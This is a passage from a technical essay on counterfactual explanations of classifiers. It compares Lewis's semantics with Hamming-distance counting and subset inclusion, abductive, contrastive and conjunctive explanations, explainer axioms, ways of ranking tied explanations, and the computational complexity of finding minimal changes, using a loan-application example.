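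Liu and Lorini prove that their conditional is true exactly when $C$ holds at all the closest inputs where $A$ holds, which is Lewis's rule with closeness measured by counting. If there are finitely many features and $X$ includes them all, the conditional meets every condition of VC. If $X$ leaves some out, centering can fail. Suppose $X$ contains only employment. Then every employed applicant is as close to Alice as she is to herself. That includes employed men, whom the classifier accepts, so "If Alice had been employed, she would have been rejected" is false, even though she is employed and the classifier rejected her.

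Their models need not contain every combination of values. A model might leave out pregnant men, for example. The closest input that makes a pregnant applicant male then also makes the applicant not pregnant, so two features change although the "if" clause mentions only one. The earlier result, that changing only the features in the "if" clause gives the single closest input, therefore depends on the model containing every combination.

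Liu and Lorini also use the conditional for classifiers that sometimes abstain. If the classifier makes the same decision on all the closest inputs where it does decide, that decision serves as an approximate answer; otherwise there is none. Ignatiev and colleagues apply the same idea to explanation by using "or" to join all the closest inputs that change the decision. For the first loan applicant, this gives "the salary or the job".

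### Replacing any ranking with a count

This shows that counting satisfies Lewis's principles, but not whether it also makes extra principles true. Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues stated a theorem on that question for both logics in 2023. If there are infinitely many basic variables, any statement that is true at some world of a VC model is also true at some world of a VC model in which Hamming distance determines the ranking, and the same holds for VCU. If the theorem is correct, counting adds no principle to either logic, because any principle that fails under some ranking of Lewis's also fails under some count.

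The obvious way to prove it would be to keep the worlds of the original model and invent variables that put them at the right distances from one another. That doesn't always work. Imagine three worlds, one red, one green and one blue. From the red world, green is closer than blue. From green, blue is closer than red, and from blue, red is closer than green. Lewis's conditions allow this, since each world has its own ranking. But Hamming distance is symmetric, meaning that it is the same in both directions, so it would have to satisfy

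$$d(r,g) < d(r,b) = d(b,r) < d(b,g) = d(g,b) < d(g,r) = d(r,g)$$

which makes $d(r,g)$ smaller than itself.

The problem is the symmetry. Alenda, Olivetti and Schwind (2009), in *Comparative concept similarity over Minspaces*, show that if the distance from one world to another may differ from the distance back, distances can represent any centred ranking that always has a closest world, using each world's place in the ranking as its distance. There is also some reason to want asymmetry. Lehmann, Magidor and Schlechta (1999), in *Distance Semantics for Belief Revision*, see no obvious reason why closeness must be symmetric. They imagine an agent whose test for some fact is reliable when the fact holds and unreliable when it doesn't. The alternative looks remote to the agent in the first case, but in the second the agent can hardly tell the two apart.

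Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues remove the circle by copying worlds. Take this statement about the red world: if it had not been red, it would have been green; in that case, if it had not been green, it would have been blue; and then, if it had not been blue, it would have been red. Checking it only requires visiting four worlds in turn, so the proof unfolds the model into a tree, using a construction that Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern published in 1994. The tree starts at the world where the statement is true. For each conditional that matters there, the proof adds a branch to a copy of a closest world that settles whether the conditional is true. It repeats this at each copy for the conditionals nested inside. A statement has finitely many conditionals, so the tree is finite. In this example, the tree is a single chain of red, green, blue and red worlds, with no circle because the two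 red worlds are separate.

Next, each branch gets a weight, with closer worlds on lighter branches. The last step is to turn the weights into disagreements about variables. The paper's method for doing this contains a slip. On a chain of three worlds joined by branches of weight 1, it puts neighbours 3 apart and the two ends 2 apart, when the distances should be 2 and 4. A simpler method that works is to give each branch its own batch of new variables, which are true at every world beyond that branch. In the table, each colour also has a yes-or-no variable, so worlds of different colours already disagree on two variables.

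| World | New variables that are true there | Distance to the next world |
|---|---|---|
| red | none | 3 new + 2 colour = 5 |
| green | $a_1, a_2, a_3$ | 2 new + 2 colour = 4 |
| blue | $a_1, a_2, a_3, b_1, b_2$ | 1 new + 2 colour = 3 |
| second red | $a_1, a_2, a_3, b_1, b_2, c_1$ | |

From the green world, the blue one is 4 away and both red ones are 5 away, so blue is the closest world that isn't green. From the blue world, the second red one is 3 away and the green one is 4 away. The statement about the first red world is therefore true, and counting alone determines the ranking. In other cases, each batch's size is the intended distance minus the number of original variables on which the two neighbours already differ.

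This is enough to prove the theorem for VC. Without uniformity, the only worlds possible from each world in the tree can be itself and its own branches, so the count only has to order those branches correctly.

### Why the theorem fails for VCU

In VCU every world in the tree is possible from every other, so the worlds possible from a given world include the ones nearer the root. Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues deal with this by making the weights shrink along each branch, as in the table, so that the next world is always closer than the previous one. This works for the statement about the first red world but not for every statement, and the theorem is false for VCU.

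Requiring the circle to hold at every world gives a counterexample. Consider the statement that there are worlds of all three colours, that every world has exactly one colour, and that, necessarily, any red world would have been green if it had not been red, any green world would have been blue if it had not been green, and any blue world would have been red if it had not been blue. This statement is true in the original three-world model, which is a VCU model.

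Now suppose Hamming distance determines the ranking. The closest non-red world to a red world must be green. The closest non-green world to that green world must be blue, and it must be closer than any red world, including the first one. The distance from green to blue is therefore smaller than the distance from red to green. By the same reasoning, the next distance is smaller still, and so on without end. But Hamming distances are whole numbers, or infinite if two worlds disagree on infinitely many variables, so they cannot keep decreasing forever.

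In the table, the closest non-red world to the second red world is the blue one, 3 away, so it is false at that red world that if it weren't red, it would be green. Adding a closer green world only moves the problem elsewhere. The mistake in the proof is in its key lemma, which skips statements joined by "and" as straightforward. Such a statement can combine a description of a world with a claim about what would have been true there, and the tree guarantees nothing about these combinations at the ends of its branches.

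If distances could be fractions, the circle could hold everywhere, because an endless chain of worlds could have steps of 1½, 1¼, 1⅛ and so on. Counting rules this out by combining symmetry with whole-number distances, a combination that Lewis's logic does not require. Counting adds no principle to VC, but it adds one to VCU, which suits classifiers better, and that principle rules out such circles. Few people would object to excluding them from a ranking of loan applications. But an applicant may object to symmetry itself, since they could reasonably think that gaining a permanent job is a bigger change than losing one.

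### What the hidden variables can do

Even the correct half of the theorem does little to determine which features to count. Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues describe their result as a way to implement any abstract notion of distance with "hidden variables". But the classifier in their loan example has three features, and they acknowledge that a finite list conflicts with the infinite supply of variables the proof relies on.

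Adding hidden variables can change which accepted input is closest to the second loan applicant, who has none of the three features. If we count only those features, the closest accepted input is the one in which she gains only the permanent job. Suppose somebody thinks that getting the job is a bigger change than getting the salary and the citizenship together. They can add two variables that are true exactly when an applicant has a permanent job, such as "has a notice period" and "belongs to the employer's pension scheme". Getting the job now changes three variables, while getting the salary and the citizenship changes two. The closest accepted input is therefore the one with the salary and the citizenship, and Hamming distance still determines the ranking. The proof uses the same freedom to divide a description into features that the earlier objection pointed out. Counting can reproduce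 so many rankings because the person building the model chooses what to count, so the theorem gives no reason to count the features that a bank happens to store.

Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues call Hamming distance the "right" measure for explaining classifiers with yes-or-no inputs because the inputs are independent of one another. Independence lets us change one input without changing the others, but it doesn't make all the changes equally large.

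Agreement with Lewis's logic is a weak test of agreement with Lewis, because a measure can fit the logic and still conflict with his views about closeness. Every ranking by Hamming distance satisfies the limit assumption, which says that there is always a closest world, because any collection of whole numbers has a smallest member. Lewis rejected that assumption because of cases like the man over 7 feet tall, but his logic does not capture this view, since accepting the assumption adds no principle to the logic.

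Esteves (2025), in *A Logic of Stability*, proposes a measure that follows Lewis's 1979 paper more closely. On this measure, two worlds are more similar the longer they share a common history. The resulting distance is an *ultrametric*, which means that

$$d(x, z) \le \max\big(d(x, y),\, d(y, z)\big)$$

Hamming distance is not an ultrametric. Changing an applicant's job moves her by 1 and then changing her salary moves her by another 1, which puts her 2 away from where she started. In an ultrametric, two steps of 1 can never take her further than 1. If we measure closeness by shared history instead, we get an ultrametric, and all worlds that diverged from ours yesterday are equally close, however many things have gone differently since then. Such a measure gives no reason to prefer few changes.

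When the list of features is fixed and finite, hidden variables can't be added, and counting is more restrictive than Lewis's logic. For the second applicant, take the sentence "if she had had the job, or else both the salary and the citizenship, she would have had the job". If every combination of values is available, counting makes this sentence true for any classifier, because one change is fewer than two, whereas Lewis's logic allows it to be true or false.

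Liu and Lorini's axioms capture this restriction completely, so everything true of the conditional under counting can be proved from them. Their conditional abbreviates a longer formula built from the operators $[Y]$. With finitely many features, each $[Y]$ reduces to a single operator meaning "at every input", combined with a finite list of possible values for the features in $Y$. The remaining axioms say that each input gets exactly one decision and that inputs with the same values get the same decision. With infinitely many features, a conditional that compares all of them would be infinitely long, so $X$ must contain only finitely many.

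### Comparing rules as well as facts

Worlds can also be compared without counting. Lehmann and colleagues describe two methods that computer scientists proposed in the 1980s for revising beliefs. Dalal's counts the statements on which two worlds differ, while Borgida's compares the sets of differences by inclusion. *Ceteris paribus logic in counterfactual reasoning* (2016) defines a version of inclusion for counterfactuals, on which two worlds are incomparable if each preserves something the other does not.

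Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals*, build on inclusion and add a second component. A state is a pair $S = (C, V)$. The *valuation* $V$ is the set of basic statements that are true, and the *causal base* $C$ is a set of rules, all of which must hold under $V$. A state $S'$ is at least as similar to $S$ as $S''$ is if

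$$C \cap C'' \subseteq C \cap C' \quad \text{and} \quad V \,\Delta\, V' \subseteq V \,\Delta\, V''$$

where $V \,\Delta\, V'$ is the set of statements whose truth differs between the two valuations. So $S'$ has to keep every original rule that $S''$ keeps, and it may change only facts that $S''$ also changes.

Their first example is a video game in which pressing key 3 makes a character jump. Nobody is pressing a key and the character is standing still. If the player had pressed key 3, two states would tie for closest to the actual one. In the first, the rule holds and the character jumps, which changes two facts and no rules. In the second, the rule fails and the character stays where it is, which changes one fact and drops one rule. Because of the tie, it is true only that the character *might* have jumped. If we add to the "if" clause that the rule still holds, the character *would* have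 jumped.

This defines Lewis's "small miracle" precisely, as a minimal change to the causal base that allows the "if" clause to be true. Backtracking leaves the causal base unchanged.

The main result concerns *actual causes*, the events that brought about an outcome on a particular occasion. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so removing her throw alone would not prevent the outcome, but her throw still caused it. Joseph Halpern's definition handles this case by setting Suzy's throw to "no" while holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. The bottle then survives. In general, a set of facts is an actual cause if changing it, with some other facts held at their actual values, would prevent the outcome, and no smaller part of the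 set would be enough.

Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues get the same verdict from similarity alone. They keep the children's decisions fixed and look at the closest states in which Suzy doesn't throw. In one, only the rule linking her throw to her decision fails, so Billy's rock hits and the bottle shatters. In another, the rule that determines whether Billy's rock hits also fails, so his rock still doesn't hit and the bottle stays whole. The first state keeps more rules, but the second keeps the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit. Neither is closer than the other, so both count as closest, and the bottle might not have shattered if Suzy hadn't thrown. If Billy hadn't thrown, only the fact that he threw would have to change, and Suzy's rock would still have shattered the bottle.

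Their theorem holds whenever the rules contain no causal loops. A set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold, with the background variables at their actual values throughout:

1. The facts in the set and the outcome are all true.
2. If all the facts in the set had been false, the outcome might not have happened.
3. However one sets the variables in any smaller part of the set, the outcome would still have happened.

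Halpern has to say that there is *some* choice of other facts to hold fixed. Here the incomparable closest states supply the choices, so the definition doesn't need to mention these choices or interventions.

If someone writes out every state and every comparison, a computer can check whether a conditional is true in time that grows polynomially with the size of the model, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of statements and rules. Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues therefore consider the problem where the input is just a formula, a finite list of possible rules and one state, and prove that it is *PSPACE-complete*. This means that a program can solve it with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the input, though perhaps not in a reasonable time, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable with that much memory. The proof of hardness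 works even with an empty list of rules, but it uses conditionals nested inside other conditionals, which explanations of a classifier rarely need.

### A classifier whose rule stays fixed

Suppose we describe the loan classifier in this way, with its decision rule in the causal base and no rules for the features. Then "If the second applicant had had a permanent job, she would have got the loan" is false, because in one closest state she has the job but the bank's rule fails and she is still rejected. This is the same problem as the misfiring computer in Lewis's standard reading. An explanation of the classifier has to exclude such states, because it is about what the rule would have decided.

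If we allow only states with the same causal base, the rules are the same in every state, so we compare states only by inclusion of their changed facts, $V \,\Delta\, V' \subseteq V \,\Delta\, V''$. All states with a different decision differ from the actual one in that decision, so only the changed features can make one of them closer than another. The closest of these states are therefore exactly those whose set of changed features is subset-minimal. For the second applicant, the minimal changes are again to change the job alone, or to change the salary and the citizenship together.

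The definition of actual cause gives the same result. It applies only to variables that have their own rules, so each feature first needs a rule, such as "the file lists a permanent job if and only if the applicant reported one". The second applicant's lack of a job is then an actual cause of her rejection, and so is the combination of her lack of salary and lack of citizenship. The combination of her lack of a job and lack of salary is not, because changing the job alone might have got her accepted.

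However, inclusion does not preserve all of Lewis's logic. If the rules can vary, centering fails because a state that only adds a rule ties with the actual one. Fixing the rules restores centering, but Lewis's principle about what might have been true still fails because inclusion leaves some inputs incomparable. Under inclusion, if the second applicant had been accepted, she would have had exactly one of the job and the salary, and she might have had the salary. By Lewis's principle, if she had been accepted and had had the salary, she would still have had exactly one of the two. But one of the closest inputs in which she is accepted and has the salary also gives her the job. This input doesn't include the change to citizenship, so it is incomparable with the input that gives her the salary and citizenship.

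This makes it hard to defend either inclusion or counting by appealing to Lewis. His preference for exact match supports inclusion, but his logic rules it out. Counting is compatible with his logic, but his preference for exact match doesn't support it.

Inclusion has a compensating advantage, which Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues prove for their framework. A true conditional stays true when we add to its "if" clause a basic fact that actually holds. Counting lacks this property. Under counting, it is true that if the second applicant had been accepted, she would have had a permanent job. If we add to the "if" clause the fact that she has no permanent job, the closest accepted input has the salary and the citizenship instead, so the conditional becomes false. Under inclusion, the original conditional is already false, because getting the salary and the citizenship is among the closest ways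 to be accepted.

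## Stating what the explanation guarantees

The first loan applicant, an EU citizen with neither a permanent job nor the higher salary, would have got the loan with either one. Counting and inclusion give no reason to prefer either change. But with the permanent job she would get the loan whatever else was in her file, while with the higher salary she would get it only if she kept her EU citizenship. Whether an explanation shows this difference depends on how many inputs it covers, and definitions of counterfactual explanation differ a good deal on that point.

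### When one fact explains another

Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues apply their 2023 work on Hamming distance to classifiers through a short definition. A fact $A$ explains a fact $B$ if $B$ is true and, had $A$ been false, $B$ would have been false too:

$$\text{CfXp}(A, B) \;:=\; B \wedge (\neg A > \neg B)$$

The applicant's low salary passes this test. Her EU citizenship fails it, because the classifier also rejects the otherwise identical non-citizen. The definition doesn't require $A$ to be true, but centering ensures that any $A$ that passes is true. If $A$ were false, the actual world would be the closest world where $A$ is false, and $B$ is true there, so $A$ would fail the test.

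The definition puts no limit on what $A$ can be, so it allows the rejection to explain itself, since if the classifier had not rejected her, it would not have rejected her. Anyone using the definition therefore has to restrict $A$ to statements about features. Even then, the fact that she lacks the job, the salary or both explains the rejection, which is the wasteful job-and-salary answer in a different form.

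The wording of $A$ also matters. The second applicant has none of the three features. "She lacks at least one of the salary and the citizenship" explains her rejection, because having both would have got her the loan. "She lacks both" does not explain it, because the closest inputs where that statement is false give her only one of the two, and the classifier still rejects her.

None of these problems arises when $A$ is the value of a single yes-or-no feature. Otherwise, the definition needs a rule about which sets of features to consider.

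### For every completion, or for some change

Abductive and contrastive explanations supply such a rule, and Ignatiev and colleagues give their exact definitions. As before, $v$ is the instance and $f$ the classifier. A set of features $\alpha$ guarantees the decision if

$$\text{for every input } x: \quad \text{if } x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in \alpha, \text{ then } f(x) = f(v)$$

An abductive explanation (AXp) is a set that guarantees the decision and has no proper subset that also does. A set $\beta$ can change the decision if

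$$\text{for some input } x: \quad x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \notin \beta, \text{ and } f(x) \neq f(v)$$

A contrastive explanation (CXp) is a set of variables whose values can be changed to change the decision, where changing only some of them cannot. Liu and Lorini associate abductive explanations with "selected things being equal" and contrastive explanations with "other things being equal".

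| | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| First applicant (citizenship only) | {job, salary} | {job}, {salary} |
| Second applicant (none of the three) | {job, salary}, {job, citizenship} | {job}, {salary, citizenship} |

The abductive explanations and the contrastive explanations determine each other. Each kind consists of the minimal sets of features that share at least one feature with every explanation of the other kind. Computer scientists call this *minimal hitting set duality*.

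To see why it holds, suppose that a set $\alpha$ guaranteed the rejection but shared no feature with some contrastive explanation $\beta$. Changing the features in $\beta$ could then reverse the decision while leaving all of $\alpha$ as it was, which contradicts the guarantee. So a set that guarantees the decision must share a feature with every contrastive explanation. Conversely, any change that reverses the decision includes all the features of some contrastive explanation. If $\alpha$ shares a feature with every contrastive explanation, every such change alters a feature in $\alpha$, so fixing $\alpha$ guarantees the decision. The argument in the other direction is similar.

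The duality gives a reason to prefer subset-minimal changes to count-minimal ones. Suppose a lender tells the second applicant only about the smallest change, getting a permanent job. If she took {job} to be the complete list of contrastive explanations, the rule would yield {job} as the only abductive explanation, and she would wrongly conclude that lacking a permanent job was enough by itself to get her rejected. An applicant without one still gets the loan if she has both the salary and the citizenship. A list of only the smallest changes can therefore give a wrong answer to "why?", whereas the complete list of subset-minimal changes answers both "why?" and "why not?".

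A contrastive explanation names features without giving their new values, so it guarantees only that some change to those features would change the classifier's decision. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, but Amgoud and Cooper object that for features with more values, such an explanation is of no use to a person. In their example, a classifier recommends the beach in hot weather and suggests the cinema on a freezing day if the friend likes reading. {temperature} is a contrastive explanation of the cinema suggestion because hot weather would change it. Mild weather would not, and a person given only the word "temperature" can't tell which of the two would.

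### Covering every nearest input

Ignatiev and colleagues propose two kinds of explanation that say more. The *closest-world explanation* follows Lewis. It collects every input that gets a different decision at the smallest possible Hamming distance $d_{\min}$ from the instance,

$$E_v = \{\, x : f(x) \neq f(v) \text{ and } d_H(v, x) = d_{\min} \,\}$$

and joins complete descriptions of these inputs with "or":

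$$\tau(x) \;=\; \bigvee_{u \in E_v} \; \bigwedge_{j} \,(x_j = u_j)$$

For the first applicant, $E_v$ has two members, so the explanation is "citizenship and salary but no job, or citizenship and job but no salary". Ignatiev and colleagues then drop the values that each of these inputs shares with hers, which leaves "the salary or the job".

The shortened version guarantees less than the full one. Only two inputs fit the full description, and the classifier accepts both. But a non-citizen with the salary and no job fits the short version, "the salary or the job", and the classifier rejects her. The short version is therefore true only as a counterfactual in Lewis's sense, where the closest inputs keep the applicant's citizenship, and not as a general rule about who gets loans.

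The other difficulty is that the disjunction can be exponentially long, or infinite if a feature can take infinitely many values. Hamming distance ignores the size of a change, so if an income of £45,000 would have been enough, £45,001 is an equally close alternative, as is every higher income the classifier accepts. A range such as "at least £45,000" can replace a long list only if the accepted values form a few intervals.

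### One change, and what has to stay fixed

The *conjunctive counterfactual explanation* (CFXp) describes one way to change the decision and states how far the result can be relied on. It has three parts:

- the changed features $\gamma$;
- the *witness* $y$, an input that differs from the instance only on $\gamma$ and supplies the new values;
- the *support* $\delta$, a set of other features that must keep their actual values.

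Together they must guarantee a different decision, whatever happens to the remaining features:

$$f(x) \neq f(v) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } x_i = y_i \text{ on } \gamma \text{ and } x_i = v_i \text{ on } \delta$$

$\gamma$ must also be subset-minimal, meaning that no proper subset of these changed features has its own witness and support. The first applicant's instance, which Ignatiev and colleagues use as their running example, has two such explanations.

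| Changed | Witness | Must stay fixed | Free to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| salary | citizenship and salary, no job | citizenship | job |
| job | citizenship and job, no salary | nothing | salary, citizenship |

A salary of at least 3,000 euros gets her the loan as long as she remains an EU citizen, whether or not she finds a permanent job. A permanent job gets her the loan regardless of her salary or citizenship.

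Wachter and colleagues proposed a form in which all other variables remain constant. This is the extreme case where the support contains every unchanged feature, so the guarantee covers only the witness. Ignatiev and colleagues call this case degenerate because it makes the explanation too narrow. They warn that an empty support may also be degenerate, since the guarantee can then extend to inputs that have almost nothing in common with the instance.

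A support also helps with the problem of discrimination. Neither of the applicant's one-feature answers changes her citizenship, but the support of the salary explanation shows that the classifier uses it. However, one explanation can have several possible supports. Suppose a lender accepts anyone who earns enough and is either a citizen or a long-term resident, and an applicant is both but earns too little. Either her citizenship or her residence is a correct support, because either one would guarantee acceptance if she earned enough. A lender who would rather not mention citizenship can therefore report her residence.

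Ignatiev and colleagues prove several results that link the three feature-based kinds of explanation:

1. A set of features is the changed part of a conjunctive explanation exactly when it is a contrastive explanation. Given a contrastive explanation, one can always take everything else as the support, which guarantees at least the witness.
2. For every contrastive explanation and every witness to it, the witness's own decision has an abductive explanation that includes all the changed features.
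3. Subtracting the changed features from that abductive explanation leaves a valid support.

The second result depends on minimality. Suppose that some set of features guaranteed the witness's new decision without including all the changed features. Giving the instance the witness's values on that set alone would then produce the new decision while changing only some of those features, so the original change would not have been subset-minimal.

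Together, these results turn a question about the rejected applicant into one about an applicant the classifier accepts. The classifier would accept a citizen with the salary and no job because the salary and citizenship are enough together. The rejected applicant is already a citizen, so her explanation is to change the salary and keep the citizenship. An applicant with only the job and the citizenship is accepted because of the job alone, so the support is empty.

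When a classifier has more than two classes, a different decision may not be a better one. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore also define *targeted* explanations, which guarantee a particular class $q$ by requiring $f(x) = q$ instead of $f(x) \neq f(v)$.

They say that conjunctive explanations are not equivalent to Lewis's account. A conjunctive explanation need not be complete. The salary explanation doesn't tell the first applicant that having a job would have been an equally small change, so she can't work out from it what would have been different if the decision had been different. The definition also uses no distance, so it doesn't require the closest change. For the second applicant, "salary and citizenship" is a conjunctive explanation with an empty support, even though the input that changes only the job is nearer. Finally, the "if" clause can't contain "or", although Lewis allows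 it to contain anything.

Losing closeness matters little for the forward conditional given to the applicant, because a conjunctive explanation states the conditions it relies on. The conditional is true at every input that satisfies those conditions, and therefore at the closest such inputs under any ranking. Adding to the "if" clause cannot make the conditional false unless the addition contradicts a condition already in the clause.

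### Nine axioms, none of them about length

Amgoud and Cooper ask which requirements an explanation method can meet together. They define an *explainer* as a function that takes a classifier and an instance and returns a set of explanations, each a list of feature values. They state nine axioms that an explainer might satisfy.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Success | There is always at least one explanation |
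| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Instances with the same decision get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | An explanation lists only values that the instance has |
| Coreness | It lists only values common to all inputs with that decision |
| Sceptical Validity | Every input that differs from the instance in exactly the listed values gets a different decision |
| Novelty | It lists no value that the instance has |
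| Strong Validity | Every input with the listed values gets a different decision |
| Weak Validity | The instance gets a different decision once the listed values replace its own |

They prove that seven combinations are impossible. All seven include Success, which no explainer can combine with any of the following:

1. Non-Triviality and Coreness
2. Feasibility and Sceptical Validity
3. Novelty and Strong Validity
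4. Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Novelty
5. Feasibility and Weak Validity
6. Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility
7. Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty

Some of these conflicts are obvious. A non-empty list cannot contain only values that the instance has and also none of them, and replacing an instance's values with its own changes nothing. The conflict between Success, Novelty and Strong Validity is less obvious. Take a classifier that accepts anyone with exactly one of two features, and an applicant with neither. If she gains one feature, she is accepted only if she doesn't also gain the other, so no list of new values guarantees acceptance. An explainer that satisfies Novelty and Strong Validity therefore cannot return an explanation for her, which violates Success. A conjunctive explanation can guarantee acceptance by adding the absence of the other feature as support,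 but this violates Novelty because she already lacks that feature.

The axioms also separate five types of counterfactual, each corresponding exactly to a small group of axioms. *Necessary reasons* have the form "if it were not the case that $E$, the decision would have been different", and *sufficient reasons* have the form "if it were the case that $E$, the decision would have been different". (Other researchers use "sufficient reason" for an abductive explanation, which is sufficient for the actual decision.) *Global* reasons concern everyone who gets a given decision. Reasons about a single instance are *sceptical* if they hold in every relevant case and *credulous* if they need to hold in only one. The last column below gives only the subset-minimal examples for the first loan applicant.

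| Type | Axioms | For the first applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Coreness, Non-Triviality | no job |
| Sceptical necessary | Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | no job; low salary |
| Global sufficient | Strong Validity | job; salary with citizenship |
| Sceptical sufficient | Novelty, Strong Validity | job |
| Credulous sufficient | Novelty, Weak Validity | job; salary |

The higher salary alone is only a credulous sufficient reason. To make it global, we have to add the citizenship, which is the support that Ignatiev and colleagues attach to the salary. In Amgoud and Cooper's terms, a conjunctive explanation is a credulous sufficient reason plus the values that make it global. The job is already a global sufficient reason, so its support is empty.

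According to Amgoud and Cooper, nearly all existing methods produce credulous sufficient reasons. They prove this for methods that look for subset-minimal changes, count-minimal changes, or the nearest input under any distance. These methods therefore guarantee the decision only at a single input.

None of the nine axioms limits the length of an explanation. The first applicant has five credulous sufficient reasons, one for each input the classifier accepts. They include gaining both the job and the salary, and gaining the job while losing her citizenship. Amgoud and Cooper treat minimality as a further property for selecting explanations within a type, alongside diversity and plausibility. They prove that an explainer satisfies Success, Novelty and Weak Validity exactly when it returns the top of some ranking of lists of new values, in which every list that reverses the decision is above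 every list that doesn't. Ranking by count or by inclusion meets this condition, but so would a ranking that put the *longest* successful change first.

The distance threshold that Amgoud and Cooper use to model "Lewisian counterfactuals" doesn't supply the missing preference either. Under Hamming distance, the wasteful job-and-salary answer qualifies at a threshold of 3, and no answer qualifies at a threshold of 1. Lewis's own rule has no threshold and selects whatever is closest, however far away.

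Amgoud and Cooper favour necessary reasons where they exist, because people like concise explanations and one necessary reason can cover many alternatives. For example, "If it had not been hot, the suggestion would not have been the beach" covers both mild and freezing weather. Necessary reasons work less well for amounts. Suppose a lender rejects someone who earns £30,000. "If your income had not been £30,000, you would have got the loan" is a sceptical necessary reason only if every other income would have been enough, including £20,000. The lender therefore has to name a figure, which means giving a sufficient reason.

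### When several changes tie

The first applicant has two count-minimal changes, and under Lewis's rule the answer to "what would have been different?" has to cover both. The forward conditional "If you had had the salary, you would have got the loan" is true even if nobody mentions the job. Reporting only one change therefore makes the explanation incomplete but not false.

Reporting every tied change, as the closest-world explanation does, is the most faithful option but rarely practical. When Ignatiev and colleagues listed all the nearest inputs for classifiers built from decision trees, the median count among completed searches was 19 and the largest count was 17,697.

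A second option is to give a few different answers, as Wachter and colleagues recommended. Amgoud and Cooper describe diversity as the requirement that the chosen counterfactuals differ, for instance by referring to different features. Contrastive explanations are a convenient source of such answers because each changes a different set of features, so a list of them won't have separate entries for incomes of £45,000 and £45,001. The sets may still overlap, and three answers might all involve income, but a person who can't raise hers can at least look for one that doesn't.

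Lim, Prade and Richard (2025), in *Ranking counterfactual explanations*, take a third approach by selecting a single explanation. They cite research suggesting that people trust a system less when its explanations require a lot of mental effort. Their method uses a sample of recorded cases and doesn't query the classifier. It finds the cases with a different outcome that are nearest to the instance in Hamming distance, and ranks them by *counterfactual power*. The counterfactual power of a candidate explanation $b$ for an instance $a$ is the number of cases in the sample that have a different outcome from $b$ and are no further from $b$ than $a$ is. A case with high power could serve as the explanation for many people besides the one who asked.

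They illustrate this with eight invented people, modelled on data about a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. One is a white man under 25 with a medium score. The nearest people to him with a different score are a Black woman under 25 and a white woman over 45. Both have low scores, and each differs from him in two features. The younger woman could be used to explain three people's scores and the older woman two people's, so the younger woman is chosen. The explanation for the man's score is then that it would have been different if he had been female and Black.

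Lim and colleagues state that a nearest case never includes an unnecessary change. This is doubtful when the nearest case is chosen from a sample. Nobody in the table differs from the man only in sex or only in race, so we can't tell from the table whether both changes were needed. With access to the classifier, we could find out with two queries, one changing only his sex and the other only his race.

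The tests of the method used 12 public datasets, including census, loan and chess data, all with categorical rather than numerical variables. In every dataset, each case had at least two tied nearest cases on average, and in the chess data it had about six. In 100 random samples of 1,000 cases each, the ranking usually produced a unique winner for more than 80 per cent of the cases. The gap between the winner and the runner-up averaged at least a fifth of the winner's power.

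This is good evidence that the ranking breaks ties, but weaker evidence that it chooses well. Lim and colleagues also compared the winners with randomly chosen nearest cases on three measures of quality, and the winners mostly scored higher. But one measure, *capacity*, is counterfactual power divided by the number of cases in the neighbourhood, and a second, *universality*, is the same as capacity when there are two classes. Winners chosen for high power could be expected to do well on both. Only *typicality*, the share of all cases with the new outcome that lie in the neighbourhood, is a reasonably independent check.

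A further experiment used artificial data with 20 features, of which only two, three, four or six determined the outcome. On average, the winning explanations changed fewer than 60 per cent of the features that mattered. Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations don't concentrate on relevant features, but the figure can't show that, because if six features matter and changing one of them reverses the outcome, an ideal explanation changes only one of the six. The share of *changed* features that matter would be the useful figure. Their worry is still reasonable, because the largest sample had 20,000 cases out of about 3.5 billion possible ones, so even the nearest recorded case is likely to differ in some features that have no effect.

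Take all eight possible inputs to the loan classifier as the sample. The accepted inputs nearest to the first applicant are the citizen with the salary and the citizen with the job. Two rejected inputs lie one change away from the citizen with the salary: the applicant herself and the non-citizen with the same salary. Only one rejected input, the applicant, lies one change away from the citizen with the job. Ranking by counterfactual power therefore selects the salary, precisely because losing citizenship would reverse the decision again. Typicality would select the job, since three of the five accepted inputs lie within one change of the citizen with the job, counting that input itself, and only two lie within one change of the citizen with the salary. Choosing the change with the smallest support would also select the job, because the job gets her the loan whatever her citizenship and salary.

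## Computing the smallest change

A classifier with three yes-or-no features has only eight possible inputs, so a person can find the smallest change by reading a table of them. With 60 features, the table would have more than a billion billion rows, so a program has to find the change without listing every input. The difficulty depends on the kind of classifier and on whether the change has to be count-minimal or only subset-minimal.

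### Can changing at most k features flip the decision?

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, study the count-minimal version for yes-or-no features. Given a classifier $f$, an instance $v$ and a number $k$, the problem is to decide whether

$$\text{some input } x \text{ has } d_H(v, x) \leq k \text{ and } f(x) \neq f(v)$$

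A program that solves this can find the size of the smallest change by trying $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ in turn. The problem is *polynomial* for a type of classifier if some method always solves it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the classifier. It is *NP-complete* if a proposed answer is easy to check, but a polynomial method for finding one would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows such a method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, which is usually written P ≠ NP.

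The problem can be solved in polynomial time for a *perceptron*, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. Because each feature contributes to the total separately, the program can calculate how far each flip would move the total towards the other decision, make the $k$ flips that move it furthest in that direction, and check whether the decision changes.

Finding the smallest change also takes polynomial time for decision trees, and for a more general kind of flowchart called a *free binary decision diagram*, in which no path tests the same feature twice. The program works backwards from the ends of the flowchart. At each test, it computes the fewest changes needed to reach a different decision from there. Following the applicant's actual answer adds no changes, and taking the other branch adds one.

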